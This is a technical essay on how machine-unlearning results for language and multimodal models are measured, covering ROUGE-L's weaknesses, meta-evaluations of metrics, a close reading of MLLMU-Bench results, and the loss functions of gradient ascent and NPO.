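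They then combine the two checks. An answer counts as forgotten if it covers less than 30% of the key entities or contradicts the reference, and as retained if it covers more than 30% and doesn't contradict the reference. The marine biologist answer would now correctly count as forgotten, but so would the refusal and the garbled reply, because neither contains the key entity. Gradient ascent therefore got the maximum forgetting rate of 1.00 on KnowUnDo, which agrees with the ROUGE-L result. The damage showed only on the retain set, where the retention rate was 0.06.

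Detecting gibberish requires a metric other than ROUGE-L. Perplexity is the most common choice, but it works poorly. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and lower values are supposed to mean more fluent text. Endless repetition is highly predictable, so a reply that repeated "at at at" had a perplexity of 1.22, compared with 7.43 for the original model's answer.

Measures of token diversity catch this case, because they count how many different words a text uses. One of them, Brunet's index, comes from the study of literary vocabulary, and researchers have also used such measures to study language loss in Alzheimer's disease. For a text of N words with V different ones, it is

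$$BI = N^{\,V^{-0.165}}$$

and lower values mean a richer vocabulary. If "at" is the only word, V is 1 and the index equals the length of the text. The collapsed reply has an index of 128 and the original model's answer has 8.34.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues merge perplexity, Brunet's index and a third vocabulary measure into one linguistic score. It works tolerably well on KnowUnDo, where the original model scores 0.15 and gradient ascent scores 0.03. On TOFU, it ranks gibberish above fairly readable text, apparently because extreme perplexity values outweigh the other two measures. Gradient ascent got a linguistic score of 0.02 there and a fluency rating of 1.03 from GPT-4o, while one version of NPO got a linguistic score of about two billionths and a fluency rating of 3.76. Dorna and colleagues use a simpler method, a classifier trained to recognise gibberish.

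Rezaei and colleagues measure factuality with three accuracies, calculated from the GPT-4o comparison mentioned above. The first is the share of forget-set questions where the judge does not pick the true answer as the closest match. The second is the share where it picks the retain-only model's answer. The third is calculated on the retain set and accepts either answer. RMU's results on OLMo-2-7B show why the second is useful. RMU scored 0.92 on the first accuracy but only 0.08 on the second, so it usually avoided the true answer but rarely answered as a model that had never seen the data would.

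This judge's main advantage over ROUGE-L is that it ignores phrasing. But it has to choose from a set of answers that includes no gibberish or refusals, so a garbled reply can still earn credit for avoiding the truth. The method also needs a retain-only model, and the results depend on the judge's reliability. GPT-4o's separate ratings for fluency and relevance don't need a retain-only model and can penalize garbled replies. Xu, Zhao and colleagues got similar results from three human volunteers, who scored gradient ascent at 4.94 out of 5 for forgetting, 1.04 for relevance and 1.02 for fluency.

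### Testing the metrics themselves

Examples show that ROUGE-L can score answers incorrectly, but not how often. Three studies have tried to measure its reliability by applying it to models with controlled knowledge.

Dorna and colleagues designed the method using more than 450 models, which they have since released. Their first criterion is *faithfulness*, which means that a metric should score models that know the target facts higher than models that don't. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the facts about TOFU's forget-set authors and 30 without them. Some of the informed models saw the original questions and answers, some saw reworded answers, and some read biographies with the same content. The uninformed models saw only material on the remaining authors, in some cases with celebrity biographies or the forget-set questions with *wrong* answers added. As in the marine biologist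 example, but on a larger scale, the models trained on wrong answers have learned how a TOFU answer sounds without learning the facts.

The faithfulness score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the metric scores a randomly chosen informed model higher than a randomly chosen uninformed one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect metric would give 1. ROUGE got 0.79, so it ranked about 710 of the 900 possible pairs correctly.

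*Robustness*, the second criterion, concerns models that a metric has already judged to be unlearned. If a small intervention brings the facts back, the judgment was premature. One intervention is quantization, which compresses the model by storing its parameters less precisely and adds no new information. The other is relearning, in which the model trains briefly on the forget set again. A retain-only model gets the same training, and if the unlearned model recovers faster, it probably still had some of the knowledge. With m as the score before an intervention, m′ as the score after it and Δ as the increase, the formulas are:

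$$Q = \min\!\left(\frac{m}{m'},\,1\right), \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{retain-only}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\,1\right)$$

If compression raises a model's ROUGE from 0.30 to 0.40, Q is 0.75. If relearning raises the unlearned model's score by 0.4 and the retain-only model's by 0.2, R is 0.5. The harmonic mean of Q and R gives robustness, and the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness gives the overall score. A harmonic mean is suitable because it penalizes a low value in either part, and a metric that always returned the same number would be perfectly robust but useless for evaluation.

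*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) repeated the exercise on 150 unlearned models, using the same benchmark and base model. Chen and colleagues adapted it to LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU-Bench. The two papers' ratings of ROUGE differ widely.

| | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | TOFU | TOFU | MLLMU-Bench |
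| Metrics compared | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| ROUGE: faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.870 |
| ROUGE: quantization | 0.93 | 0.934 | 0.992 |
| ROUGE: relearning | 0.48 | 0.203 | 0.964 |
| ROUGE: overall | 0.70 | 0.456 | 0.921 |
| Highest-rated metric | Extraction strength, 0.85 | Unlearning depth score, 0.951 | BLEU, 0.950 |

Dorna and colleagues call ROUGE moderately faithful and moderately robust. They prefer extraction strength, which measures how little of the correct answer the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. Extraction strength also did well in Lee and colleagues' evaluation, scoring 0.875, so there is fairly good reason to report it alongside ROUGE-L on TOFU.

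The unlearning depth score is Lee and colleagues' own metric. It copies internal activity from the unlearned model into the original model, one layer at a time, and measures how much worse the original becomes at predicting the answer. If it hardly gets worse, the copied activity still carries the fact. The score needs access to both models' internals, and it did well on a test that its designers also revised. BLEU, which did best on MLLMU-Bench, is another word-overlap score. It counts matching runs of adjacent words, so it gives less credit than ROUGE-L for scattered common words.

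Dorna and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of question can matter as much as the choice of score. ROUGE's faithfulness rose from 0.79 to 0.89 with paraphrased items, and to 0.83 with an added opening that pushes the model to answer ("Sure, here is the answer:"). Both variants did slightly worse on relearning.

### Why the three ratings disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the relearning score. If ROUGE had kept its relearning score of 0.48 in Lee and colleagues' test, and its other results there had stayed the same, its overall score would have been about 0.68, close to the 0.70 that Dorna and colleagues reported.

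Lee and colleagues changed the formulas, which might seem to explain the drop. They objected that the original versions only penalise a score that rises. Compression can make a model write worse, so that its ROUGE falls whatever it knows, and the original formula gives full marks for that. This is the familiar confusion between forgetting and damage, built into the test of the metric. Their versions penalise changes in both directions:

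$$Q = 1-\frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|}, \qquad R = 1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}-\Delta_{\text{retain-only}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}|+|\Delta_{\text{retain-only}}|}$$

The objection is sound, but the new formula gives a higher score to a model that recovers too fast. In the earlier example, with gains of 0.4 and 0.2, it gives 0.67 instead of 0.5. It gives a lower score only when the unlearned model gains less than the retain-only model or gets worse. Lee and colleagues attribute ROUGE's low score to fast recovery, with unlearned models regaining far more than a retain-only model learns in one pass over the data. If they are right, the explanation must lie in the models or the relearning, and the formula would have understated the effect.

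The high rating from Chen and colleagues has a different explanation, which is partly arithmetic. For quantization, they invert every metric so that a high value means successful forgetting before taking the ratio. Suppose ROUGE-L rises from 0.15 to 0.20 after compression. The original formula gives 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, while the inverted one gives 0.80/0.85, or 0.94. When scores start low, as they do on MLLMU-Bench, the inverted ratio can stay close to 1 even if compression raises them by a large percentage.

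Inversion doesn't affect the relearning formula, because both increases change sign. A more likely cause of the relearning result is that the models had learned little that unlearning could hide. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of methods, the original model scored 0.242 on the forget set and the retain-only model scored 0.207. Rezaei and colleagues found corresponding scores of 0.99 and 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TOFU. If the original model barely outscores one that was never trained on the forget set, an unlearned model has little hidden knowledge to recover and should relearn at about the same speed as the retain-only model. R would then be close to 1 whether or not the metric is good. This explanation is consistent with Khan and colleagues' finding that models only weakly memorise MLLMU-Bench.

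Other metrics in the same study give it mixed support. The probability of the correct answer does separate the two models (0.499 and 0.254) and has a lower relearning score, 0.789. But Truth Ratio, which compares the probability of a correct answer with that of similar false ones, also separates them, and its relearning score is still 0.992.

Cloze and multiple-choice accuracy show the same pattern more strongly. Chen and colleagues rate their robustness at 0.986 and 0.954, but their faithfulness at only 0.626 and 0.604, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. On the forget set, the original model filled 13.54% of the blanks correctly and the retain-only model 12.50%. All the percentages in the paper fit a test of 96 blanks, which would mean the two models differ by one blank. Scores that stay this close to their floor are bound to look stable. On new questions about the same people, the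 retain-only model did better than the original on both cloze and multiple choice.

A third of the informed models learned the facts from biographies, so trouble filling in blanks may also explain why cloze accuracy did poorly. Cloze questions might work better with models that can handle the format.

The three faithfulness scores for ROUGE, from 0.722 to 0.870, are much closer together than the overall ratings. At these scores, ROUGE usually distinguishes informed models from uninformed ones, but it makes too many mistakes to be the only evidence in a given case. The remaining differences could be due to the data, the size of the model, the use of images or the choice of training runs, since the first and third studies differ in all of these.

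None of the three studies tests ROUGE-L on models that unlearning has badly damaged, which is where an evaluator most needs to know how the metric behaves. The rating of 0.921 therefore applies only to models that can still answer questions. The faithfulness tests used only models that had gone through ordinary training, so none had collapsed or begun refusing as a result of unlearning. For the robustness tests, all three studies excluded any model that had lost more than 20% of its utility. This makes sense, because nobody would deploy such a model, but it removes the cases in which a low score comes from damage. In Chen and colleagues' own comparison, gradient ascent reduced ROUGE-L to 0.003 on the forget set and to 0.003 or less on the retain set.

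## Reading a fall in the scores: the MLLMU-Bench results

Liu and colleagues posted the MLLMU-Bench study in October 2024 and published it at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. Generation and cloze scores fell after unlearning in a pattern that forgetting alone could not easily explain, and they suggested that the models had become worse at following instructions. The two models they tested, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, are long out of date, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the benchmark is still in use. Li and colleagues kept its three question forms when they moved to a newer model, and researchers were still using it to test new methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B in 2026.

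### People, question sets and methods

GPT-4o wrote profiles for 500 invented people, each to match a computer-generated face. The profiles include details such as birthplace, home, job, salary, parents' occupations and pets. Another 153 profiles describe real celebrities. Based on the paper's totals, each profile has ten multiple-choice, four generation and four cloze questions, half with a picture and half in text alone.

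Liu and colleagues first trained each model on all 500 invented profiles to produce the original model. They then made it forget 5%, 10% or 15% of these people (25, 50 or 75). The forget set contains questions about the people the model should forget, and the retain set covers the rest. A test set contains reworded questions about the forgotten people and images of their faces from new angles. A celebrity set covers the real people, whom no unlearning run targeted.

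MLLMU-Bench scores multiple-choice questions by accuracy and cloze questions by exact match with the profile. Free answers get a ROUGE-L score, and GPT-4o rates their factuality from 1 to 10.

The study compares five methods. Gradient ascent uses only the forget set. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, while KL minimisation adds a penalty when predictions on the retain set drift from the original model's. NPO needs a reference model, which Liu and colleagues trained on the retain set only. The fifth method adds a system prompt with the request "please do not generate any personal-related information" and changes no parameters.

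### Unlearning on text alone

Liu and colleagues also varied the forget data. One version paired each person's text with their picture, and the other used the text alone. They used gradient ascent to make LLaVA forget 25 people. On multiple choice, much as one would expect, the model forgot more on questions with a picture after unlearning with images and text, and more on questions without one after unlearning with text alone.

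On generation and cloze tasks, the text-only version lowered forget-set scores further, whether or not the question had a picture, and it also did worse on retained people and celebrities. So when a question included a picture of a forgotten person, text-only unlearning left the model better at picking the right option but worse at writing the answer.

A difference in the amount of forgetting can't produce that crossover. The text-only version should have done worse on multiple choice with pictures too if it had erased more, and should have written better answers if it had erased less. The two models must differ in some other way, and the obvious candidate is their ability to write the answer the question asks for.

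Liu and colleagues give roughly this explanation. Answering freely or filling a blank depends on following the instruction and the context, and they think unlearning disrupts how the model "aligns its responses with given instructions, context, and user expectations". They think text-only unlearning disrupts this more because text plays the central part in a multimodal model's decisions. They also note that unlearned models usually failed to follow the cloze instruction and fill the blank correctly. They say in their limitations that they have shown the gap between the two versions but have not found its root cause.

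According to an appendix, text-only gradient ascent collapsed faster than the image-and-text version, even after careful tuning. A model closer to collapse will score lower on anything it has to write, so part of the puzzle may just be that the text-only unlearning had gone further. That would explain the lower generation and cloze scores on every set, but not the crossover. A fairer comparison, which the study doesn't report, would stop both versions once retain-set ROUGE-L had fallen by the same amount, say 0.05, and then compare their forget-set scores.

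Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, found a similar trade-off with different data. They used an NPO-style method to stop LLaVA-1.5-7B from complying with unsafe requests about pictures, and counted how often the model refused or gave an irrelevant answer.

| Training data | Unsafe requests | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 10.6% |
| 1,000 image-and-text examples | 35.3% | 15.9% |
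| 1,000 text-only examples | 58.8% | 26.0% |

Text-only training raised the rate by 30 points on unsafe requests and by 15 on safe ones. Image-and-text training raised it by 7 and 5 points respectively. Text-only training did more damage, but it also had a larger selective effect, about 15 points compared with 1. Suppressing a behaviour is a different goal from removing a fact, and a measure that counts irrelevant answers as successes would give a broken model a high score.

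Results from one kind of data don't predict the other well. In *CLEAR* (2024), another benchmark of invented people, the ranking of methods on text and images together had a correlation of 0.7 with their ranking on text alone and only 0.2 with their ranking on images alone. RMU looked balanced on text, with 0.26 on the forget set and 0.59 on the retain set, but scored zero on both in the combined setting. *UMU-Bench*, a later benchmark by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), focuses on whether forgetting holds both with and without images.

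### Gradient ascent on 25 people

The main results come from image-and-text unlearning. Each score averages the questions with pictures and those without, as several of the same researchers explain in a follow-up, *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025). These are the figures for gradient ascent on LLaVA with a 5% forget set:

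| Form | Question set | Before | After | Fall | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation (ROUGE-L) | Forget | 0.645 | 0.485 | 0.160 | 25% |
| Generation (ROUGE-L) | Retain | 0.632 | 0.495 | 0.137 | 22% |
| Generation (ROUGE-L) | Celebrities | 0.479 | 0.414 | 0.065 | 14% |
| Cloze (accuracy) | Forget | 25.81% | 17.19% | 8.62 points | 33% |
| Cloze (accuracy) | Retain | 27.83% | 18.96% | 8.87 points | 32% |
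| Cloze (accuracy) | Celebrities | 17.35% | 8.66% | 8.69 points | 50% |

Gradient ascent lowered generation scores by 0.160 on the forget set and 0.137 on the retain set. If it lowers scores on any question of this kind by as much as it did on the retain set, that general effect accounts for 86% of the forget-set drop, leaving only 0.023 that might reflect forgetting of the 25 people. On cloze questions, scores fell slightly more for the retained people, so the same assumption leaves no drop to attribute to forgetting.

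The celebrity results support the same point. The celebrities never appeared in the forget data, and the models learned about them in pretraining rather than from the profiles. Even so, the models' cloze accuracy on celebrity questions fell by half, and the drop in percentage points was almost exactly the same as for the other two groups. Their ROUGE-L scores on celebrity questions held up better.

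GPT-4o's factuality ratings are consistent with the retain-set comparison. They fell from 6.78 to 3.38 for forgotten people and from 6.41 to 2.97 for retained ones, so the model ended up less accurate about the people it was supposed to remember.

Gradient ascent may still have removed some knowledge. The 25 people have only about 100 blanks in total, so chance alone can move a score near 25% by about four points. A selective loss of a few points could easily go undetected in the cloze rows.

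The results for the larger forget sets on LLaVA are also evidence against selectivity. Retained people lost more ROUGE-L than forgotten ones at both 10% (0.111 against 0.084) and 15% (0.125 against 0.093). On Idefics2, the two sets' scores fell by about the same amount at 5%. At 10% and 15% the forget set's score fell further, by 0.037 and 0.094. These are the only two runs in which gradient ascent clearly lowered the ROUGE-L of the people it targeted more than it did in the LLaVA run above.

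### Milder methods and more selective ones

The next table gives the falls in score for the other methods in the same LLaVA setting and also includes MANU, the neuron-removal method from the follow-up.

| Method | ROUGE-L, forget | ROUGE-L, retain | Cloze, forget | Cloze, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.138 | 0.124 | 9.81 | 10.93 |
| KL minimisation | 0.071 | 0.154 | 5.35 | 6.80 |
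| NPO | 0.120 | 0.117 | 3.05 | 6.46 |
| System prompt | 0.087 | 0.020 | 2.00 | 1.08 |
| MANU | 0.154 | 0.090 | 8.73 | 3.75 |

Liu and colleagues describe NPO and KL minimisation as balanced options that avoid severe damage, but "milder" would be more accurate for NPO on LLaVA. ROUGE-L fell equally on the forget and retain sets, and the cloze score fell by twice as many points for retained people as for forgotten ones. For celebrities, ROUGE-L fell by only 0.029 and the cloze score by 2.19 points, far less than under gradient ascent.

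NPO appears more selective by factuality ratings than by ROUGE-L, with a fall of 3.37 on the forget set and 2.03 on the retain set. It may have removed some facts about the 25 people while changing the wording of answers about everyone, in which case the fall in ROUGE-L mostly reflects the change in wording. NPO also did much better on Idefics2 with 75 people to forget, where it lowered ROUGE-L by 0.183 on the forget set and only 0.048 on the retain set, the largest selective fall in the study.

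The system prompt results are harder to interpret. The prompt names nobody, so the model has no way to tell the 25 people to be forgotten from the other 475, and scores should fall equally for both sets. Yet the forget set lost more ROUGE-L in all six combinations of model and forget-set size. On Idefics2 with 50 people to be forgotten, the score fell by 0.141 on the forget set and 0.009 on the other set.

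Liu and colleagues write in an appendix that they added the prompt to "the unlearned model". If this means a model that had already been unlearned by another method, the difference makes sense, but the baseline then measures the effect of that method as well as the prompt. If they used the original model, something in the evaluation separates the two sets, and a similar gap for any other method proves little. The printed answers don't show which model they used, because the prompted model refused one of six open or cloze questions in each set and answered the rest correctly.

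MANU shows what a selective result would look like. It lowered forget-set cloze accuracy about as much as gradient ascent did, but lowered accuracy on retained people less than half as much. Accuracy fell about five points more on the forget set than on the retain set, a gap only slightly larger than chance could produce with 100 blanks. The result also hasn't held up well, since Chen and colleagues saw ROUGE-L rise on both sets when they ran MANU themselves.

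### What each explanation predicts

If unlearning damages instruction-following, generation and cloze scores should fall on every set, including celebrities, and they did. But several other explanations predict the same fall, so this result doesn't distinguish between them.

Multiple choice is a better test because it requires so little instruction-following that losing this ability should hardly lower the score. With 75 people to forget, gradient ascent lowered LLaVA's retain-set accuracy from 48.06% to 40.43%. This is a loss of 16%, but guessing among four options scores 25%, and accuracy above that level fell by 33%, from 23.06 points to 15.43. Cloze accuracy also fell by 33%. With 50 people to forget, the losses were 22% for multiple choice and 31% for cloze. A model that had only stopped following instructions shouldn't have lost so much on multiple choice.

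(The corresponding figures for 25 people are unsafe to use. Eight of the 24 multiple-choice accuracies in that setting are identical to two decimal places for LLaVA and Idefics2, probably through a copying error.)

A general collapse of the model would explain the even losses at least as well. Liu and colleagues found that models which forgot more also did worse on MMMU, which tests reasoning about images, and on LLaVA-Bench, which rates how helpful a model's answers are. A loss of reasoning is broader than a loss of instruction-following. *MLUBench* (2026) reports that the damage to LLaVA's answers accumulates over repeated rounds of unlearning with gradient difference.

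Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, ran gradient ascent on the same benchmark and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer was free of gibberish. With 50 people to forget, LLaVA's retain-set ROUGE-L fell from 0.497 to 0.206, but the average probability was still 81%, so gibberish can't account for most of that fall. With 75 people, ROUGE-L and the average probability both dropped to about zero.

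Liu and colleagues' gradient ascent still scored 0.460 on retained people with 75 people to forget. The two studies used the same method, benchmark and model family, but one ended with a working model and the other with a broken one. Their training data and settings differed, and the strength of "gradient ascent" evidently varies widely. The results diverged even though *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that MLLMU-Bench gives more consistent results than *CLEAR*, where small changes in learning rate or batch size often collapse the model.

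One example from Cai and colleagues supports an explanation closer to Liu and colleagues'. After gradient ascent, LLaVA was losing the grammar of the answer before its content. It began to favour broken phrases such as "This am", while the word fragments that make up "Copenhagen", the private fact, tended to survive. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CUSE* that only about 20% of the tokens in an answer are highly sensitive to the target, so a method that penalises every token equally mostly penalises ordinary language.

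Another possibility is that the model lost neighbouring facts. The 500 profiles have the same fields and were learned in the same round of training, so a change aimed at one person's job or home could easily disturb another's. Liu and colleagues noticed this in wrong answers about retained people. One woman lives in Vancouver and studied at Cambridge, but after gradient ascent Idefics2 gave her university as the University of British Columbia. This explanation fits the celebrity results less well, because the celebrities' facts came from elsewhere and cloze accuracy on them still halved.

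Shared syntax may better explain the fall in the celebrities' scores. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier evidence that unlearning does the most harm to questions with the same syntax as the forgotten ones. For example, making a model forget when the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born can affect its answer to "When was Donald Trump born?". MLLMU-Bench asks about the same kinds of personal detail throughout, so training a model not to complete "This person lives in" for 25 people might make it worse at completing that phrase for others. An evaluator could test this by asking about retained people in sentence patterns that never occur in the forget set. If accuracy recovered, that would show the model had kept the facts.

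Shorter answers explain the least of the fall in scores. They could lower ROUGE-L without any loss of knowledge, but cloze answers are already only a few words long, and GPT-4o's factuality rating shouldn't depend much on length. We can't tell how much length affected ROUGE-L, because the paper describes its score as recall in the main text and as F1 in an appendix, and length affects the two differently.

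### Reading the printed answers

The paper prints each method's answers to six open or cloze questions about forgotten people and six about retained ones. These are four of gradient ascent's answers about retained people:

| Question | Correct answer | Answer after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| What is her favourite hobby? | Making pottery and spending time with her cat | 1000000 |
| She currently lives in [Blank]. | Copenhagen, Denmark | She was born in USA. |
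| What is his favourite food? | Sushi | He likes fried chicken. |
| Where did she go to school? | University of Cambridge | She graduated from University of British Columbia. |

All four would count as losses of retained knowledge, but the first two show a different fault from the last two. A model that answers "1000000" may still know about the pottery, while one that answers "fried chicken" has understood the question but got the fact wrong.

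Of gradient ascent's twelve example answers, seven are the right kind of answer but give the wrong fact, and the other five are garbled or respond to something else. The examples show both forgetting and damaged instruction-following. Wrong facts are more common, although the paper's explanation focuses on instructions. Liu and colleagues chose the examples, so the proportions could be quite different in the full results.

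The remark about unfilled blanks fits gradient ascent better than the other methods. Of gradient ascent's four printed cloze answers, two are unrelated sentences, one is "dogggggg" and one is "English teacher for sure!!". NPO, KL minimisation and the system prompt filled all four blanks neatly, even when their answers were wrong. In this small sample, the problem seems to come from gradient ascent rather than from unlearning in general.

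Exact match doesn't distinguish forgetting a fact from failing to follow instructions. For a blank about a pet turtle named Shelly, gradient difference made Idefics2 return the whole sentence with "parrot" in the gap, but the same sentence with "turtle" would also have scored zero. The factuality rating doesn't distinguish the two faults either, because under its instructions nonsensical, irrelevant and completely incorrect answers all score 1 or 2.

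Liu and colleagues could have tested the explanation directly by counting the kinds of wrong answer across the whole benchmark, since they had the models' answers. They don't report how many blanks stayed empty or how long the answers were, and they use their two general tests, MMMU and LLaVA-Bench, to measure reasoning and helpfulness rather than instruction-following on its own. They also trained a retain-only model for NPO but don't report its scores, so the tables don't show how low a forget-set score should go.

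### A rule for tables like these

The first step is to compare the forget set and the retain set in the same question form. With F for the forget-set score and R for the retain-set score,

$$\text{selective fall} = (F_{\text{before}} - F_{\text{after}}) - (R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}})$$

For gradient ascent on 25 people, this gives 0.023 for ROUGE-L and −0.25 points for cloze. If the two sets start from very different levels, comparing the share of its starting score that each set lost is also useful.

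The second step is to read the model's answers, whatever the subtraction gives. If both sets' scores have fallen by about the same amount, the answers about the retained people show whether the model is losing facts, refusing or failing to do what the question asks. If the forget-set score has fallen much further, the forget-set answers need the same check. Damage can be concentrated in those answers, as it was in the model that could only repeat "Harry", and it would then be mistaken for successful forgetting even after subtracting the retain-set fall.

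Cai and colleagues' results fail the first step because they measure forgetting by multiple choice and retention by ROUGE-L. With 50 people to forget, gradient ascent scored 25.3% on the forget set, almost the same as LLaVA before it had seen the profiles (25.2%), which suggests complete forgetting. But the same model lost 59% of its ROUGE-L on retained people, and there is no forget-set ROUGE-L to compare with that loss. The clean-text scores help with the second step. A version trained to prefer "I don't know" scored only 0.057 on retained people, far below gradient ascent's 0.206, yet its text was 92% clean, so it had probably learned to refuse questions about everyone.

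Ding and colleagues report ROUGE-L scores for both the forget set and the retain set. Their method lowered the forget-set score by 33.6% and kept the retain-set score 1.2% above the strongest earlier method's. This is much better evidence of selective forgetting than anything in the 2024 results for LLaVA, though a reader would still want to see what the model now writes about the people in the forget set.

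## How unlearning methods damage instruction-following, and what limits the damage

Gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training damage a model in different ways, and their loss functions explain much of the difference. In the formulas below, x is a question, y is its answer, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives that answer. This probability is the product of the answer's token probabilities, and p₀(y | x) is the same probability under the original model.

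### Gradient ascent

$$\ell_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Ordinary training has a natural end because it raises the log probability of an answer, which can't go above zero. Gradient ascent lowers that log probability, and since there is no lower limit, it can keep reducing its loss long after the model has stopped giving the answer. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024) links the risk of collapse to this lack of control over how far the model drifts from its original state.

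Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace the problem to the gradient. For one token with probability p,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

Gradient ascent pushes harder on a token as the token's probability p falls, but the push grows much less than the factor 1/p does. That factor rises from 2 when p is 0.5 to 1,000 when p is 0.001, but ∇p shrinks as p does. In terms of the score that the model's last layer gives the token, the two factors multiply to 1 − p, which rises only from 0.5 to 0.999. In ordinary training this quantity shrinks as the model learns, because p approaches 1, whereas in gradient ascent it approaches 1 and stays near it, because p approaches 0.

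Gradient ascent also suppresses ordinary words. Along with "Oslo", it makes the model less likely to produce "She lives in", which the model needs to say where anyone lives. If the training text includes the marker that ends a reply, the model also becomes less likely to stop. This may explain an example in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). After gradient ascent with a retain term, a model correctly said that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then continued with "Its work as a work work work". The reply still got the maximum ROUGE-L recall score.

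Wang and colleagues also estimated at each step how much an update on the forget set would harm performance on other data. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5% of TOFU's authors, the harm on retained data was about as large as the effect on the forget set. The harm was greatest between steps 20 and 40 of about 60.

The damage may also depend on the form of the question. Yuan and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people, using 20 questions about each, and then gave it general tests. TriviaQA consists of short factual questions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K of school maths problems. Utility combines several scores on questions about other people, whom the model should remember. All three unlearned models in the table also had ordinary training on a retain set.

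| Model | Utility | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 51.1% | 63.8% | 75.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 7.4% | 58.8% | 27.1% |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.0% | 53.5% | 69.3% |
| Maximum entropy | 0.49 | 48.5% | 62.5% | 69.5% |

The NPO model got no TriviaQA questions right but kept more than 90% of its maths score, so it could still read a problem and work out an answer. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the TriviaQA score fell because the benchmark's short questions and answers resemble the forget set. This is plausible, but no one has tested it by asking the same trivia in another form.

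The paper's own method, maximum entropy, replaces gradient ascent with a loss that cannot fall below zero. It trains the model to spread probability evenly over its whole vocabulary on forget-set text, and the loss reaches zero when the spread is perfectly even. Results outside the forget set are much better than with gradient ascent, but an even spread produces random words, so the method trains the model to answer forget-set questions with gibberish.

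### Adding a retain term

The usual remedy for gradient ascent is a second loss on the retain set. These are the versions that gradient difference and KL minimisation use:

$$\ell_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \ell_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Gradient difference rewards only the words of the reference answer, while KL minimisation also preserves the probabilities the original model gave to other words at each point, so in principle it should protect alternative phrasings.

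Wang and colleagues recommend KL as the default because it had the stronger protective effect in their gradient analysis. In tests, however, gradient difference preserved more performance in five of six comparisons. Four come from *ReLearn*, where Xu and colleagues tried both terms with gradient ascent and with NPO on two benchmarks. The other two come from Yuan and colleagues, who tried the same combinations when unlearning knowledge about real people. On TOFU, for example, NPO's retain-set ROUGE-L was 0.50 with gradient difference and 0.23 with KL. The exception was gradient ascent on KnowUnDo, where the score was 0.26 with KL and 0.10 with gradient difference.

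Neither term sets a lower bound on the forget loss, so a large enough fall in that loss can outweigh any rise in the retain loss. Gradient ascent can therefore still wreck the model if it runs for long enough.

### Negative preference optimization

Ruiqi Zhang and three co-authors introduced NPO in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). They started from DPO and kept only its penalty on unwanted answers. With r as the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one, the loss is

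$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. To find the gradient, write r^β as exp(β(log p_θ − log p₀)). Since p₀ is fixed, the derivative of r^β with respect to log p_θ is βr^β. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[w\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

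This is the gradient used in gradient ascent, with each answer weighted by w. Before unlearning, r and w are both 1. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.67 when the answer is half as likely as before, to 0.18 when it is a tenth as likely and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. As β approaches zero, w stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent, as Liu and colleagues note in their paper on neuron pruning. The loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with making NPO more stable.

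The choice of β matters more than it may appear because r is measured over the whole answer. If each token in a 20-token answer becomes 20% less likely, r is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. With β = 0.9, the value Liu and colleagues used, the weight is already down to about 0.04, even though a model that originally gave each word a very high probability would still produce the same answer. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.78. A large β may therefore leave the fact in place, while a small one removes most of the protection.

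NPO slows collapse but can still allow it. The weight shrinks each update without changing its direction, so NPO still suppresses ordinary words along with the private fact. The weight also starts at 1 for every answer, so the first steps are the same as gradient ascent, and it never quite reaches zero. *Simplicity Prevails* calls the weighting ineffective early in unlearning and adds that comparison with the original model distributes unlearning unevenly across easy and hard examples. Its alternative, SimNPO, drops that comparison and bases the weight on the answer's average log probability per token.

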